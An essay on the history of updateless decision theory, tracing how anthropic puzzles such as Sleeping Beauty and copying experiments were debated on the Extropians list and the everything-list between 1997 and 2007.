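# Anthropic puzzles as a motivation for updateless decision theory

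## Uncertainty about who and when you are

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in August 2009. In most theories of choice, an agent first updates its beliefs based on what it has observed, then picks the action that looks best given those updated beliefs. A UDT agent skips the first step. Dai has said that he arrived at the theory through puzzles about copies, amnesia and the number of observers in the world. Philosophers call such puzzles anthropic, a term for reasoning about what you can conclude from the fact that you are here to observe anything.

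The idea developed on two mailing lists and a forum. The Extropians list, busiest in the 1990s, was for people who expected technology to lift the limits on human life and intelligence. The everything-list, which Dai started in 1998, is about the hypothesis that all possible universes exist. LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is a group blog and forum on rationality, decision theory and artificial intelligence.

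### The ordinary procedure

Suppose you think this morning that the probability of rain is 0.3. You assign a utility of −1 to carrying an umbrella in any weather, −5 to getting soaked, and 0 to a dry walk with free hands. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of −1. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.3 × −5, or −1.5, so you should take it.

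Now you look at the barometer, and it reads high, as it does on 80% of dry days but only 20% of wet ones. Updating means replacing your prior probabilities with probabilities conditional on what you have observed. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of rain as (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8), a little under 0.1. Leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected loss of only about half a point, so it is the better choice.

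### Knowing the world but not your place in it

The uncertainty about rain is uncertainty about what the world is like. You can also be uncertain about where or when you are within the world, as Elga (2000) points out in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. This is usually called self-locating uncertainty. Dai calls it indexical uncertainty, after words like "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who says them, where and when.

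The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells the standard examples. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and fixed the sack only when he came to believe that *he* was making a mess. David Lewis took the point further by imagining two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know every fact about their world, yet neither knows which of the two he is.

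Lewis thought that decision theory could accommodate all this with very little change, by assigning probabilities to pairs of a world and a position in it instead of to worlds alone. But updating these probabilities is a problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the Bayesian rule makes you permanently certain of what you have observed. That works for facts that don't change, such as the atomic number of lead. But a professor who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon should lose that certainty by noon, and under the rule she can't. Philosophers agree that the rule needs repair and have proposed many repairs since about 2008, but they disagree about which one to adopt.

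### Sleeping Beauty

Most philosophers learned of this trouble through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, put her back to sleep with a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all of this, and no waking feels different from any other. When she wakes, what credence (degree of belief) should she have that the coin landed heads?

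Halfers answer 1/2. They argue that Beauty knew on Sunday that the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once, so waking up taught her nothing and her credence should not change. Thirders answer 1/3. They argue that if the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of all the wakings would be heads wakings, and Beauty has no reason to think this waking is unusual.

Elga is a thirder, and his argument doesn't rely on long-run frequencies. On waking, Beauty could be in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so the two tails situations must be equally likely. The researchers could just as well toss the coin after waking her on Monday, since they wake her that day whatever the result. If she then learned that it was Monday, her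 credence in heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and would not have been tossed yet. Heads and Monday is therefore as likely as tails and Monday. This makes all three situations equally likely, so her credence in heads on waking should be 1/3.

To resist this, a halfer must give up one of the steps, usually the second. If Beauty gives heads 1/2 and splits the rest evenly between the two tails situations, at 1/4 each, then on learning that it is Monday she must raise heads to (1/2) / (3/4), or 2/3, for a coin that has not yet been tossed. Lewis, who defended 1/2 in a reply to Elga, accepted this result, but most people find it implausible.

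Thirders must also accept that Beauty's credence in heads drops from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she has learned nothing that rules out any way the world might be and is not given the drug until after Monday's waking. Elga concedes both points. His explanation is that Beauty has gone from treating the time as irrelevant to the coin to treating it as relevant: on waking she thinks that it might be Tuesday, and if it is Tuesday then heads is impossible. More oddly, she is certain on Sunday that her credence will change, even though she expects no new information and no mental lapse before it does. A plan she makes on Sunday may therefore look wrong to her when she wakes, which is why bets on Sleeping Beauty became a test for theories of choice.

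### Observers as random samples

The two answers rest on two general rules, which Bostrom (2002) stated and named in *Anthropic Bias*. The book is about evidence that is biased by how it is collected, such as a catch of fish from a net that lets small ones through. Our existence biases our evidence in a similar way, because nobody observes a world without observers.

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random draw from the actual observers in your reference class. The reference class is the set of observers among whom you count yourself, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the rule that, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers in them who could be you. LessWrong's *Self-Indication Assumption* gives another version, in which you reason as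 if you were a random draw from all *possible* observers, each weighted by the probability of existing.

Bostrom illustrates the rules with a machine that tosses a fair coin and creates people in dark rooms. One result creates a single man with a black beard. The other creates two men, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. You find yourself in one of the rooms. With SSA alone, you give the two-man result a probability of 1/2, because your only evidence so far is that the coin is fair. Adding SIA doubles the weight of the two-man result, which raises its probability to 2/3. Then the lights come on and you see that your beard is black. This was certain if there is one man but had a probability of 1/2 if there are two, so the probability of the two-man result falls to 1/3 with SSA alone and to 1/2 with SSA and SIA together.

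Sleeping Beauty has the same structure, with wakings in place of men. If the reference class is Beauty's wakings in the experiment, every member is in the position she finds herself in, however the coin landed, so SSA alone leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. Adding SIA doubles the weight of tails, because tails contains twice as many wakings, and the probability of heads falls to 1/3. Neal (2006) attributes the two answers to the same assumptions in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*.

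But the halfer result depends on keeping the reference class narrow. Suppose Beauty's class also includes N waking moments outside the experiment that she knows are not hers. On heads, one moment in N + 1 is like her present one; on tails, two in N + 2 are. Putting these fractions into Neal's general formula for SSA without SIA gives a credence in heads of (N + 2) / (3N + 4). This is 1/2 with no outside moments and 3/7 with one, and it approaches 1/3 as N grows. If Beauty also assumes SIA, the size of the class cancels out of the formula and her credence is 1/3 for every N, provided the class includes everyone who might have observed what she has.

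Bostrom excludes rocks, bacteria and armchairs from the reference class, and treats chimpanzees, Neanderthals and superintelligent computers as borderline cases. He compares choosing the class to choosing a prior, which Bayesians already accept. Neal replies that a prior expresses a belief about the world, whereas a choice of reference class does not, so that choice should not change your beliefs about a coin. This is a strong objection to SSA on its own. SIA avoids it but always favors universes with more observers, and Neal rejects both rules. He conditions instead on the fact that someone exists with exactly your memories, which gives Beauty a probability of 1/3 for heads.

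SSA also leads to the Doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter devised and John Leslie developed. If you are a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, you are much more likely to be roughly the 60 billionth if there will be a few hundred billion of us in total than if there will be hundreds of trillions. You should therefore think early extinction more probable than the ordinary evidence about asteroids, wars and other risks suggests. Bostrom shows that SIA exactly cancels this shift. SIA multiplies the probability of a total population of n by n, and SSA then multiplies it by 1/n, your chance of having your birth rank.

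### Acts and policies

All these rules are about what to believe. Choosing an action also requires a decision theory, and the two leading ones disagree once copies are involved. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on your choosing it.

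Suppose two copies of you are in separate rooms. Each can either keep $1 or give it up, in which case the other copy receives $3. You think so much alike that the other copy has a 90% chance of giving if you give, but only a 10% chance if you keep. An EDT agent who cares about her own winnings gives, because she expects 0.9 × $3 = $2.70 from giving and $1 + 0.1 × $3 = $1.30 from keeping. A CDT agent reasons that her choice can't affect the other copy's. Whatever the chance that the other copy gives, keeping leaves her a dollar better off, so she keeps. Bostrom, in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of the same book, illustrates the difference between signs and causes with a falling barometer, which is a good sign of rain but doesn't cause it. For the CDT agent, her own giving would likewise be a sign that the other copy gives, but not a cause.

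CDT and EDT agents both observe, update, and then choose an act. The alternative is to choose a policy beforehand, meaning a rule that assigns an action to every observation you might make. In the umbrella example the two methods give the same result, since "take it unless the barometer reads high" is the best policy on waking and also what you would decide at the door. They can recommend different actions when what happens to you depends on what you *would* have done on some other observation.

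In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice announces that if Bob steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up. Suppose she would lose 10 from the theft and another 20 from taking revenge. Bob can tell what sort of person she is, and he steals with probability 0.5 from people who let things go and 0.05 from people who don't. Alice then loses 5 on average with a policy of letting go and 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 with a policy of revenge, so revenge is the better policy. Yet once Bob has stolen, revenge only adds 20 to her losses, so a CDT agent doesn't carry it out. Preferring one plan beforehand and a different action when the time comes, with no change in your goals, is called dynamic inconsistency.

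In the form updateless decision theory (UDT) reached in 2010, an agent compares whole policies using the probabilities and preferences it had before observing anything, then does whatever the best policy prescribes for what it has actually observed. Dated mailing-list posts can do much to settle whether anthropic puzzles led Dai to this idea. Whether the puzzles support the idea is a separate question, because a puzzle can lead someone to one solution even when it has other good ones. On LessWrong's own reference page, the motivation for UDT is dynamic inconsistency, not anthropic puzzles. The main example there is counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin, asks you for money on tails, and would have paid you a large sum on heads if you were the kind of person who pays on tails.

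## Bets about being copied, 1997–1998

Dai (1997) introduced himself to the Extropians list on 20 September 1997 with a puzzle, *copying related probability question*. A volunteer takes a sleeping pill, and while he sleeps an experimenter tosses a fair coin. On heads, the experimenter makes an exact duplicate of him and wakes the original and the clone in separate, identical rooms, where neither can tell which he is. On tails, the volunteer wakes alone in one of the rooms. Everyone who wakes has to say how probable it is that he is a clone and that the coin landed heads. The experimenter then tells the original that he is not a clone and asks him about the coin again.

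Dai saw two possible sets of answers and said that he preferred the second, though his reasons were "not terribly convincing".

| | You are a clone | The coin landed heads | Heads, once you know you are the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Set B | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

This is Sleeping Beauty with copies in place of wakings and heads and tails swapped. It predates by about eighteen months Dreier's (1999) *The Case of Sleeping Beauty*, which put Beauty's problem to a Usenet newsgroup for puzzles. Set A is the halfer's position, which follows from SSA if the reference class contains only the people in the experiment. Set B is the thirder's position, which follows from SIA.

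### Two places to put the one-half

Yudkowsky (1997), replying the next day, derived set A. The coin is fair and the sleeper learns nothing about it by waking up, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. If the coin landed heads, he is equally likely to be the clone or the original, so each of those cases has a probability of 1/4. Learning that he is the original rules out the clone case. That leaves 1/2 for tails and 1/4 for heads, so the probability of heads is now 1/3.

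Dai also started from 1/2, but as the probability the original should give heads after learning that he is the original. Suppose, Dai wrote, that the experimenter tells you that you are not a clone, and that while you slept a coin toss decided whether to boil a glass of water. You should obviously give heads 1/2. The same is true if heads meant storing a scan of your brain in a computer. Dai thought it was also true if heads meant that a duplicate of you exists in another room, since this is only one more rearrangement of matter that you can't observe.

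The probability of "heads, and I am the original" is half the probability of being the original, by the premise just given. It is also half the probability of heads, because on heads the sleeper is equally likely to be the original or the clone. The probability of being the original therefore equals the probability of heads. The probability of being the clone is half the probability of heads, since clones exist only on heads. The sleeper must be either the original or the clone, so these two probabilities add up to 1. The probability of heads is therefore 2/3, and the probability of being the clone is 1/3.

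Yudkowsky agreed that being told you are not a clone is irrelevant if heads only meant boiling a glass of water, but he denied that it is irrelevant if heads could have meant cloning you. In his counterexample, he tosses coin A, tosses coin B only if A lands heads, and gives you $20 only if B lands heads too. If you didn't get $20, the probability that A landed tails is 2/3. He argued that not being a clone is like not getting the money, because both rule out something that could have happened only on heads, whereas being told you are not a clone rules out nothing if heads only meant boiling water.

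The analogy is flawed because the two-coin game has only one player. On heads he may get the money, and then nobody is there to hear that he didn't. In the copying experiment there is an original however the coin lands, and he always hears that he is not the clone. Yudkowsky came close to this objection two days later, when he remarked that perhaps only with cloning can one of him *always* be told "You exist and are not person B". Dai raised a different objection. If a clone in the next room lowers the original's answer to 1/3 but a boiled glass of water leaves it at 1/2, he asked, what about a clone that is 1% or 10% defective, or one that dies immediately after waking? He could see no consistent place to draw the line.

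Both sets can lead to an odd change of mind. With set B, the sleeper says 1/2 at bedtime and 2/3 on waking. With set A, he says 1/2 both times, but Dai pointed out that if a small flaw in the copying let the original tell at once that he was the original, he would go to bed saying 1/2 and wake up saying 1/3. Yudkowsky replied that the clone, if there is one, would then be certain of heads, and that the two changes balance. They do balance, since a 3/4 chance of answering 1/3 and a 1/4 chance of answering 1 average out at 1/2.

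Bostrom joined the thread because he was working on the Doomsday argument. Dai told him that set B amounted to the "self-indication axiom", and that the copying puzzle at least had a clear reference class, one's potential clones. Bostrom (1997) thought the axiom "very dubious (and probably false)" and pointed out that the actual world also contains outsiders, people who have nothing to do with the experiment. In an example he took from John Leslie, God creates ten people on heads and one on tails. Without the axiom, finding yourself alive is no evidence about the coin if there are no outsiders. But if a thousand outsiders exist either way, learning that you were created because of the toss favours heads by nearly ten to one. Dai answered that the sleeper never thinks he might be an outsider, so their number can't matter to him, just as the number of red balls in an urn can't matter once you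 know that the ball in your hand isn't red. He put the odds at exactly ten to one with or without outsiders.

### Counting people

The cryptographer Hal Finney (1997) tried to settle the question by counting. He defined the probability of an event as the fraction of times a person would have experienced it over many repetitions, and he expected this definition to spread because people who predicted their experiences well would prosper. He assumed that everyone who came out of one run entered the next, and he drew the family tree for six tosses that alternated between heads and tails, which ended with eight people. On average, they were new clones on 1/4 of the tosses and experienced heads on 1/2 of them. Excluding the tosses on which they were new clones, the average share of heads was 49/160, or about 0.31, which is close to set A.

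Finney found the mistake before noon the same day. Three heads in six tosses is typical of coins but not of the people who come out of this experiment, because a run with many heads produces many more of them. So he counted the people across all 64 possible sequences, from one person after six tails to 64 after six heads. The total is 729 people, who have lived through an average of exactly four heads in six tosses, or 2/3, as in set B.

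The corrected count is right, but it doesn't settle which set to average over. The fraction of tosses that land heads is one half when averaged over the 64 runs and two thirds when averaged over the 729 people. Both are true frequencies of the same experiment, and the two sides were already arguing about whether the sleeper should think of himself as a random person or as someone in a random run.

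Dai rejected the argument Finney offered in his support. He argued that if the experimenter killed every clone when the experiment ended, the sleeper's beliefs on waking should not change, but the long-run frequencies would, because only originals would survive to be counted and they would have seen heads half the time. The example defeats Finney's method, which relies on the survivors' histories. It is a weaker objection to counting awakenings, as thirders do for Sleeping Beauty, because two thirds of the awakenings still follow heads whatever happens to the clones later.

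### What the sleeper would bet

Finney also doubted the 2/3 answer, because of how it worked out in bets. Suppose that before the experiment you bet $200 to win $100 on heads, because you expect to believe afterwards that heads had a 2/3 chance. On tails you lose $200. On heads you win $100, but there are now two of you to share it, so each gets $50. A 1/3 chance of losing $200 against a 2/3 chance of gaining $50 is a bad bet. If you stake only $100 to win $100, you have a 1/3 chance of losing $100 and a 2/3 chance of gaining $50, which breaks even. Finney concluded that you should act on 1/2 even if you will find afterwards that the probability is 2/3, and he guessed that people who ignored cloning in their probabilities might do best.

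Dai aimed his bet at the third answer in set A. Someone who gives heads a probability of 1/3 should think it fair to lose $3 on heads and win $1.50 on tails. But every run has exactly one original, so an experimenter who offers the original this bet each time will collect $3 in half the runs and pay out $1.50 in the other half, an average profit of 75 cents. In Dai's general version, an original who gives heads a probability of a loses 1/a dollars on heads and wins 1/(1 − a) dollars on tails, and the experimenter profits whenever a is less than 1/2.

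Finney found that the original could defend himself by staking $200 against $100 that the coin landed tails. If it did, he wins $100 and there is one of him. If it landed heads, he loses $200, but two of him share the loss, so the gain and loss per person are equal. Finney argued that cloning halves your property but doubles your capacity to earn, so a bet can be reasonable for you even though the other party expects to profit from it. He did not draw the further conclusion that two different views support this bet. A man who thinks heads and tails equally likely, and who cares about the average wealth of his copies, will bet at two to one on tails. So will a man who cares only about himself and believes that heads has a probability of 1/3, so an onlooker can't tell from the bet alone which view a man holds.

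Less than half an hour later, Finney used Dai's betting argument against set B. Someone who wakes and gives heads 2/3 should accept a bet that wins $1.50 on heads and loses $3 on tails. (Finney's message reverses the stakes, but his argument needs this bet.) An experimenter who makes one such bet per run again gains 75 cents on average. Finney wrote that the only way to avoid this loss is to answer 1/2 both before and after learning that you are the original. This works as betting advice, but the two probabilities are inconsistent, at least for someone who admits that on heads he might be the clone. Learning that he is the original would leave heads at 1/2 only if he had thought there was no chance of being the clone.

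Finney's trap also depends on the experimenter betting only once per run. If he bets with everyone who wakes, he pays $1.50 twice on heads and collects $3 once on tails, so he makes no profit. Yudkowsky saw that the odds depended on the number of bets. If he were told that he was the original, he would bet at even odds, since the experimenter makes one bet with an original however the coin lands. If he weren't told, he would put up $200 against $100 on heads, because the experimenter would win $200 from one uncopied person on tails or lose $100 to each of two copies on heads. These are the odds of set B, although Yudkowsky had argued for set A, and he complained that he had no new information to account for them.

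All of this assumed something about what one copy's money is worth to the other, and Bostrom noticed it. A clone "may or may not" value money that goes to the other clones as much as money of his own, Bostrom wrote. He need not think an outcome half as good because he has to share it, since he might regard the other clone as another part of himself. Bostrom took this as a reason to look for a cleaner example, one in which nobody has to divide any earnings. But it can also be read as the answer to the betting arguments. Offer everyone who wakes a chance to win $100 if the coin landed heads, and assume that the copies, being alike, either both accept or both refuse. The most that the sleeper should be willing to stake is then:

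| Probability he gives to heads | Cares only about his own money | Cares equally about both copies' money |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $100 | $200 |
| 2/3 | $200 | $400 |

A $200 stake is consistent with either a selfish man who believes set B or a man who believes set A and also wants his copies to do well. Ordinary bets also reflect both beliefs and values, but with those we can usually pick a prize that is worth the same whatever the outcome. In this bet, the coin determines how many people receive the prize, so the prize's value depends on the outcome unless we have already settled how a copy's winnings count.

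### A probability that changes at midnight

The shift from 1/2 to 2/3 still needed an explanation. Finney illustrated the problem by supposing that the copying will happen at midnight. Before midnight, you must give heads a probability of 1/2, yet you already know that afterward you will give it 2/3, having learned only that time has passed. Three years later, Elga conceded the same oddity in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

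Finney then considered a larger case, in which you make a thousand-to-one bet overnight and arrange for a million copies of yourself to be made if you win. He asked whether you would wake up convinced that you had won. By Set B's way of counting, you would, at odds of about a thousand to one in favour. He also asked whether it would be good advice to make many copies of yourself whenever something good happens. He tentatively answered yes, and said that copying would make good events more probable, but only "retroactive[ly]", as seen by the people who exist afterwards. This qualification matters to anyone deciding whether to bet, because the copies don't improve the chance of winning and would have to split the winnings a million ways.

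By 15 October Dai thought the problem was the usual notion of probability. In *many minds interpretation of probability* he proposed that the probability of a statement, for you, is the fraction of all minds in exactly your state that live in worlds where it is true. Before the experiment, half of the minds in your state live in heads worlds. Afterwards two thirds do, because each heads world now contains two such minds. The fraction changes without anyone learning anything. Dai still thought that a Dutch book argument (one showing that a person with the wrong probabilities will accept bets that are certain to lose him money) fixed the original's answer at 1/2 and so the waking answer at 2/3. But he granted Yudkowsky's point that a Bayesian needs new information to get from 1/2 to 2/3, and that there didn't seem to be any. He wrote that the Bayesian interpretation "seems to fail when cloning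 is involved".

Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE*, invited the Extropians on 15 January 1998 to join the everything-list, and the topics he suggested included what probabilities to give to the universes one might be in. On 18 February, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he started a thread called "predictions" with a variant of the copying puzzle. In this version, the subject sees the coin land, and the machine then duplicates her if it was heads. Maloney (1999), a list member who revived the thread because he thought nobody had resolved it, set out the conflict. The chance that she will see heads is 1/2. If she sees heads she will go on remembering it, so the chance that she will later remember heads should also be 1/2. But if a hundred people go through the experiment, about fifty see heads and are duplicated, and about a hundred of the resulting 150 people remember heads, which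 gives a chance of 2/3.

The new version removes the sleeping pill and the hidden coin, so the puzzle no longer seems to be about ignorance. Everyone in it knows how the coin landed as soon as it lands. But the meaning of "I will remember heads" is unclear when someone who may become two people says it beforehand. Bostrom (1998) had raised this question on the list in February 1998, observing that the phrase could mean that at least one continuation of me will have the memory, or that a continuation picked at random will. In April he tried to get rid of the "I" altogether. He supposed that a person is duplicated only if two coins both land heads, and that afterwards everyone sees a card of a different colour. Someone who remembers that the first coin landed heads, and who has a yellow card, can ask whether the person with the yellow card will find that the second coin landed heads too. That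 is a question about the world, and he can reasonably give a probability of 2/3, since two of the three people with his memory will find heads.

Bets were no more help in this version than in the old one. Suppose you pay $15 on tails and win $10 on heads. Finney (1999) reasoned that if each duplicate gets $10 after the copying, the bet is good, because a 2/3 chance of $10 outweighs a 1/3 chance of losing $15. If the payment comes before the copying, each duplicate ends up with $5 and the bet is bad. But if the prize is a kiss worth $10 to you, the bet is good even if the kiss comes before the copying, because both duplicates remember it. This did not persuade Maloney, who expected to be only one person afterwards and saw no reason to care that a copy of him had $10. He wanted the probability of *becoming* someone who had seen heads, and he thought he needed it before he could choose. If he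 settled on 1/2, he would refuse the $10 bet. Someone who also gave heads 1/2 but cared about both duplicates would take it, since heads would be worth $20 to him.

### Probability as part of decision theory

Another thread from February 1998 discussed a scheme Dai had described in which, if all the branches of a quantum world are real, an experimenter could grow richer on average by arranging to die in the branches where he is poor. Bostrom compared it to raising the average standard of living by killing the poor. Dai agreed with the comparison but objected that there must be something wrong with a theory on which Russian roulette is rational. Bostrom answered that what is rational depends on your goals. Killing off the poorest 99% of your future continuations might be rational if you care only about their average prosperity, but not if you also care how many there are, as most of us do.

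Dai drew a more radical conclusion on 15 March, in "probability and decision theory". He asked whether probability has any meaning outside decision theory and, in the passage quoted by Finney (1998), said that it seems not to. If so, one has to choose a decision theory before asking what probability the copied sleeper should have, because the probabilities come with the theory. But Dai could not see how to choose one. Testing decision theories by how well they predict what people do would require reasoning with probabilities, which were now part of what he was testing. Finney suggested looking at which theories would evolve among creatures that replicate, perhaps in a toy universe, and saw nothing circular in using probability to study evolution. Probability had worked well in many fields, he said, even if it worked less well for Dai's copying paradoxes. Finney's suggestion helps explain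 how people came to reason as they do, but it is less useful to someone facing a copying machine, since such machines played no part in human evolution.

Dai raised a further obstacle in the "predictions" thread that spring. We normally say that the effects of a choice are the events that would not have happened without it. But if every possible universe exists, every decision in every universe is already fixed. Dai could not find a larger collection of universes in which he chooses differently, so he no longer knew what the effects of a choice were. Bostrom asked why there couldn't be such a collection.

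## Choosing for all one's copies at once, 1999–2007

Dai had concluded that probabilities come with a decision theory, but he didn't have one, and in January 1999 he returned to the probabilities. In *consciousness based on information or computation?*, Dai (1999) compared two pairs of computers. In the first pair, both machines independently run the same AI program on the same inputs. In the second, one machine runs the program and the other copies its state after every operation. If consciousness depends on computation, the second pair contributes as much consciousness as a single machine, since only one computation takes place. If it depends on information, the second pair contributes twice as much, since two copies of the program's state exist at any time.

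Dai was asking about measure, the weight of an experience among all the experiences that exist. People on the everything-list needed such a weight because they supposed that every possible experience occurs in some universe. One member suggested that only whether a program runs at all matters. Dai replied that every experience would then have the same measure, which is possible only if the number of experiences is finite. In April, Dai gave Bostrom the reason, which is that nobody can spread probability evenly over infinitely many separate cases.

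### Weight by length of description

The proposal Dai posted on 21 January is now called UDASSA, from "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". An observer-moment is a stretch of experience too short to contain any noticeable change, and it can be written as a string of bits, as in a very detailed brain scan. The universal distribution gives each string a weight equal to the chance that a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, prints it when fed random bits. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 1/2^n, so the strings that short programs can print have most of the weight. The self-selection assumption is that your chance of being in an observer-moment is proportional to its weight.

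A program can print an observer-moment by generating a universe and then finding the moment in it. If generating the universe takes n bits and finding the moment takes m, the program adds 1/2^(n+m) to the moment's weight. A moment that takes ten more bits to find than another in the same universe therefore gets about a thousandth as much weight from that universe.

The amount of information needed to find the moment matters because a trivial program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually print every pattern, including the pattern of your mind. As Finney restated Dai's answer, that pattern lies in so much garbage that you would need a huge amount of information to point to it, so the counting program contributes almost nothing. The same answer applies to a vat of water. You could select a few of its billions of molecular collisions that match the firing of your neurons, but a program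 that selected them would need to be about as large as a simulation of your brain.

Dai had leaned towards basing consciousness on information rather than computation, because nobody had formally defined what it takes for a physical system to run a computation. Mallah (1999), in *The implementation problem*, replied that nobody had defined when a physical system contains the right information either. UDASSA needs neither definition, because it replaces the question of whether a system is conscious with the question of how much it contributes to a given mind. Since its weights are unequal, they can add up to a finite total even with infinitely many observers.

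UDASSA was less help with the puzzles about copies. Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* applies it to Sleeping Beauty and gets no settled answer. If the three wakings take equally long programs to specify, each has the same weight and the probability of heads is 1/3. But perhaps one bit specifies the coin and, on tails, a second bit specifies the day. Each tails waking then has half the weight of the heads waking, and the probability of heads is 1/2. The right answer depends on the lengths of the shortest programs, which nobody knows.

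Dai made only modest claims for the self-selection part, which he compared to the odds of the deal in a card game. Once you have seen your hand, those odds no longer help you play, though they help explain why you got those cards. In the same way, he wrote, the premise that you are a random selection can't support new conclusions, because you already know who you are. This reasoning doesn't cover people who don't know who they are, such as the sleeper in his 1997 copying puzzle.

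### The die and the ninety duplicates

By 2007 Dai had given up both halves of UDASSA. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Dai (2007) attacked the self-selection half with an example. A mad scientist has destroyed your brain while scanning it and imprisoned you in a computer simulation. You can't escape, but you can win financial support for your spouse and children. The scientist throws a fair ten-sided die, and you must guess whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 duplicates of you before you answer. The simulations are identical and deterministic, so the copies will all give the same answer.

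There are 100 of you across the ten possible throws, 91 if the die landed on 0 and one for each of the other nine results. If you are equally likely to be any of them, the probability that the die landed on 0 is 0.91, which seems to favour guessing that it did. But that guess supports your family in only one case out of ten, whereas the opposite guess supports them in nine. Dai would make the opposite guess, because the number of copies makes no difference to the outcome he cares about.

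Stathis Papaioannou, another list member, objected that the example duplicates you but not your family. He argued that the problem would change if the scientist duplicated them too, or if the prize were something you enjoyed yourself. It would, but the change fits Dai's argument. With the families duplicated, guessing 0 supports 91 families in one case, and the other guess supports one family in each of nine cases. Someone who wants to help as many families as possible can then work out that he should guess 0 by counting families.

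Finney thought that the 0.91 would be compelling if the copies ran for a few days and became 91 different people. But he expected that you would still ignore it when you chose, and he took this as a sign that the example didn't test the probability. Dai answered, "we end up ignoring it, so why bother?" You can keep the 0.91 and still guess correctly if you treat each of the 91 copies as responsible for only 1/91 of the result. Guessing 0 then scores 0.91 × 1/91, or 0.01, against 0.09 for the other guess, which is the same ratio of one to nine. So the example doesn't prove that the probability is wrong, but it does show that you can choose well without it and that you will choose badly if you simply guess whatever it makes more likely.

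The second part of the argument, which Dai later reposted on LessWrong in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, is about the universal distribution. There are infinitely many universal Turing machines, each gives different weights, and nobody has a reason to prefer one. Every such machine also leaves out the parts of mathematics that no computer can work out. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) had imagined aliens who sell black boxes that solve the halting problem, which is to tell for every program whether it will ever stop. No computer program can do this. Someone who reasons from the universal distribution could never come to believe that such a box works, even if it passed every test human scientists could think of.

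Dai tried to replace the universal distribution with one that weights each mathematical set by the length of its description. This raised the question of which formal set theory to use, and the new distribution still left out some conceivable things, such as a device that decides whether any statement about sets is true. He then concluded that he didn't need an objective measure, because if you are not a random sample, you don't need a distribution to be sampled from, and the weights on outcomes can express how much you care about them.

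According to *UDASSA*, when Paul Christiano reinvented UDASSA in 2011, Dai told him that it had been Dai's main approach to anthropic reasoning until he gave it up in favour of UDT. This doesn't quite fit the dates, because Dai rejected UDASSA almost two years before he proposed UDT. But he rejected it by asking what would happen if all his copies gave the same answer, a question he had been recommending since 2001.

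### The oracle

Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, started from the difficulty of choosing a reference class and asked how something outside every reference class could make use of a theory of everything. Most proposals exclude anything that isn't conscious. So he imagined a non-sentient oracle whose builders want it to achieve some goal, such as the greatest social welfare, by answering the questions people send it. It answers a question as follows:

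1. It simulates all possible worlds and looks in them for instances of itself that are about to answer this question, ignoring any whose measure is insignificant.
2. For each answer it could give, it estimates the consequences for all the worlds together if every one of those instances gave that answer.
3. It gives the answer whose consequences best serve its goal.

Someone who applies SSA has to choose a reference class. The oracle also picks out a set of instances, but that set is already fixed as whatever is running its program on this question, because those are the instances whose answer it is choosing. Bostrom's outsiders, who have nothing to do with the experiment, make no difference unless the goal concerns them. The oracle also never considers which instance it is, since every instance will give the same answer.

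A person can follow these steps too, since none of them requires the oracle to lack consciousness. Dai wrote that if you face a bet on a coin, the coin came up heads in some worlds and tails in others, and all of these worlds contain instances of you that seem the same from the inside. You can compare what happens if they all accept the bet with what happens if they all refuse.

In the copying experiment of 1997, the experimenter duplicates the sleeper on heads. Suppose everyone who wakes is offered a bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $150 on tails. A man who gives heads worlds and tails worlds equal weight can choose without deciding whether the probability of heads is 1/2 or 2/3. If everyone accepts, the two people in a heads world gain $200 in total, and the one person in a tails world loses $150. He should therefore accept if he cares about the total wealth of his copies, but refuse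 if he cares about their average wealth, because the average gain on heads is only $100.

A man who cares only about himself can't use this procedure to decide what to do. The oracle's goal ranks whole worlds by what happens in them, and "my money" doesn't refer to a single sum in a heads world, because two people there can use those words.

### Mallah's objections

Jacques Mallah, who had argued with Dai about implementation in 1999, replied the next day. He pointed out that the oracle already relies on measure when it ignores insignificant instances, and that the person with the coin does too, because they need to know whether thoughts of the type "I saw heads" or "I saw tails" have the greater measure. Mallah called each type's share of the total its "effective probability", because it does roughly what a probability does in decision theory.

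He was right that the method needs weights from somewhere. In the bet above, if heads worlds have only 40% of the weight, accepting loses $10 on average (0.4 × $200 − 0.6 × $150), so the man who counts his copies' total wealth should refuse. But these are weights on worlds, which anyone betting on an ordinary coin also needs. The reference class problem comes from dividing each world's weight among the people in it, a step Dai's method leaves out.

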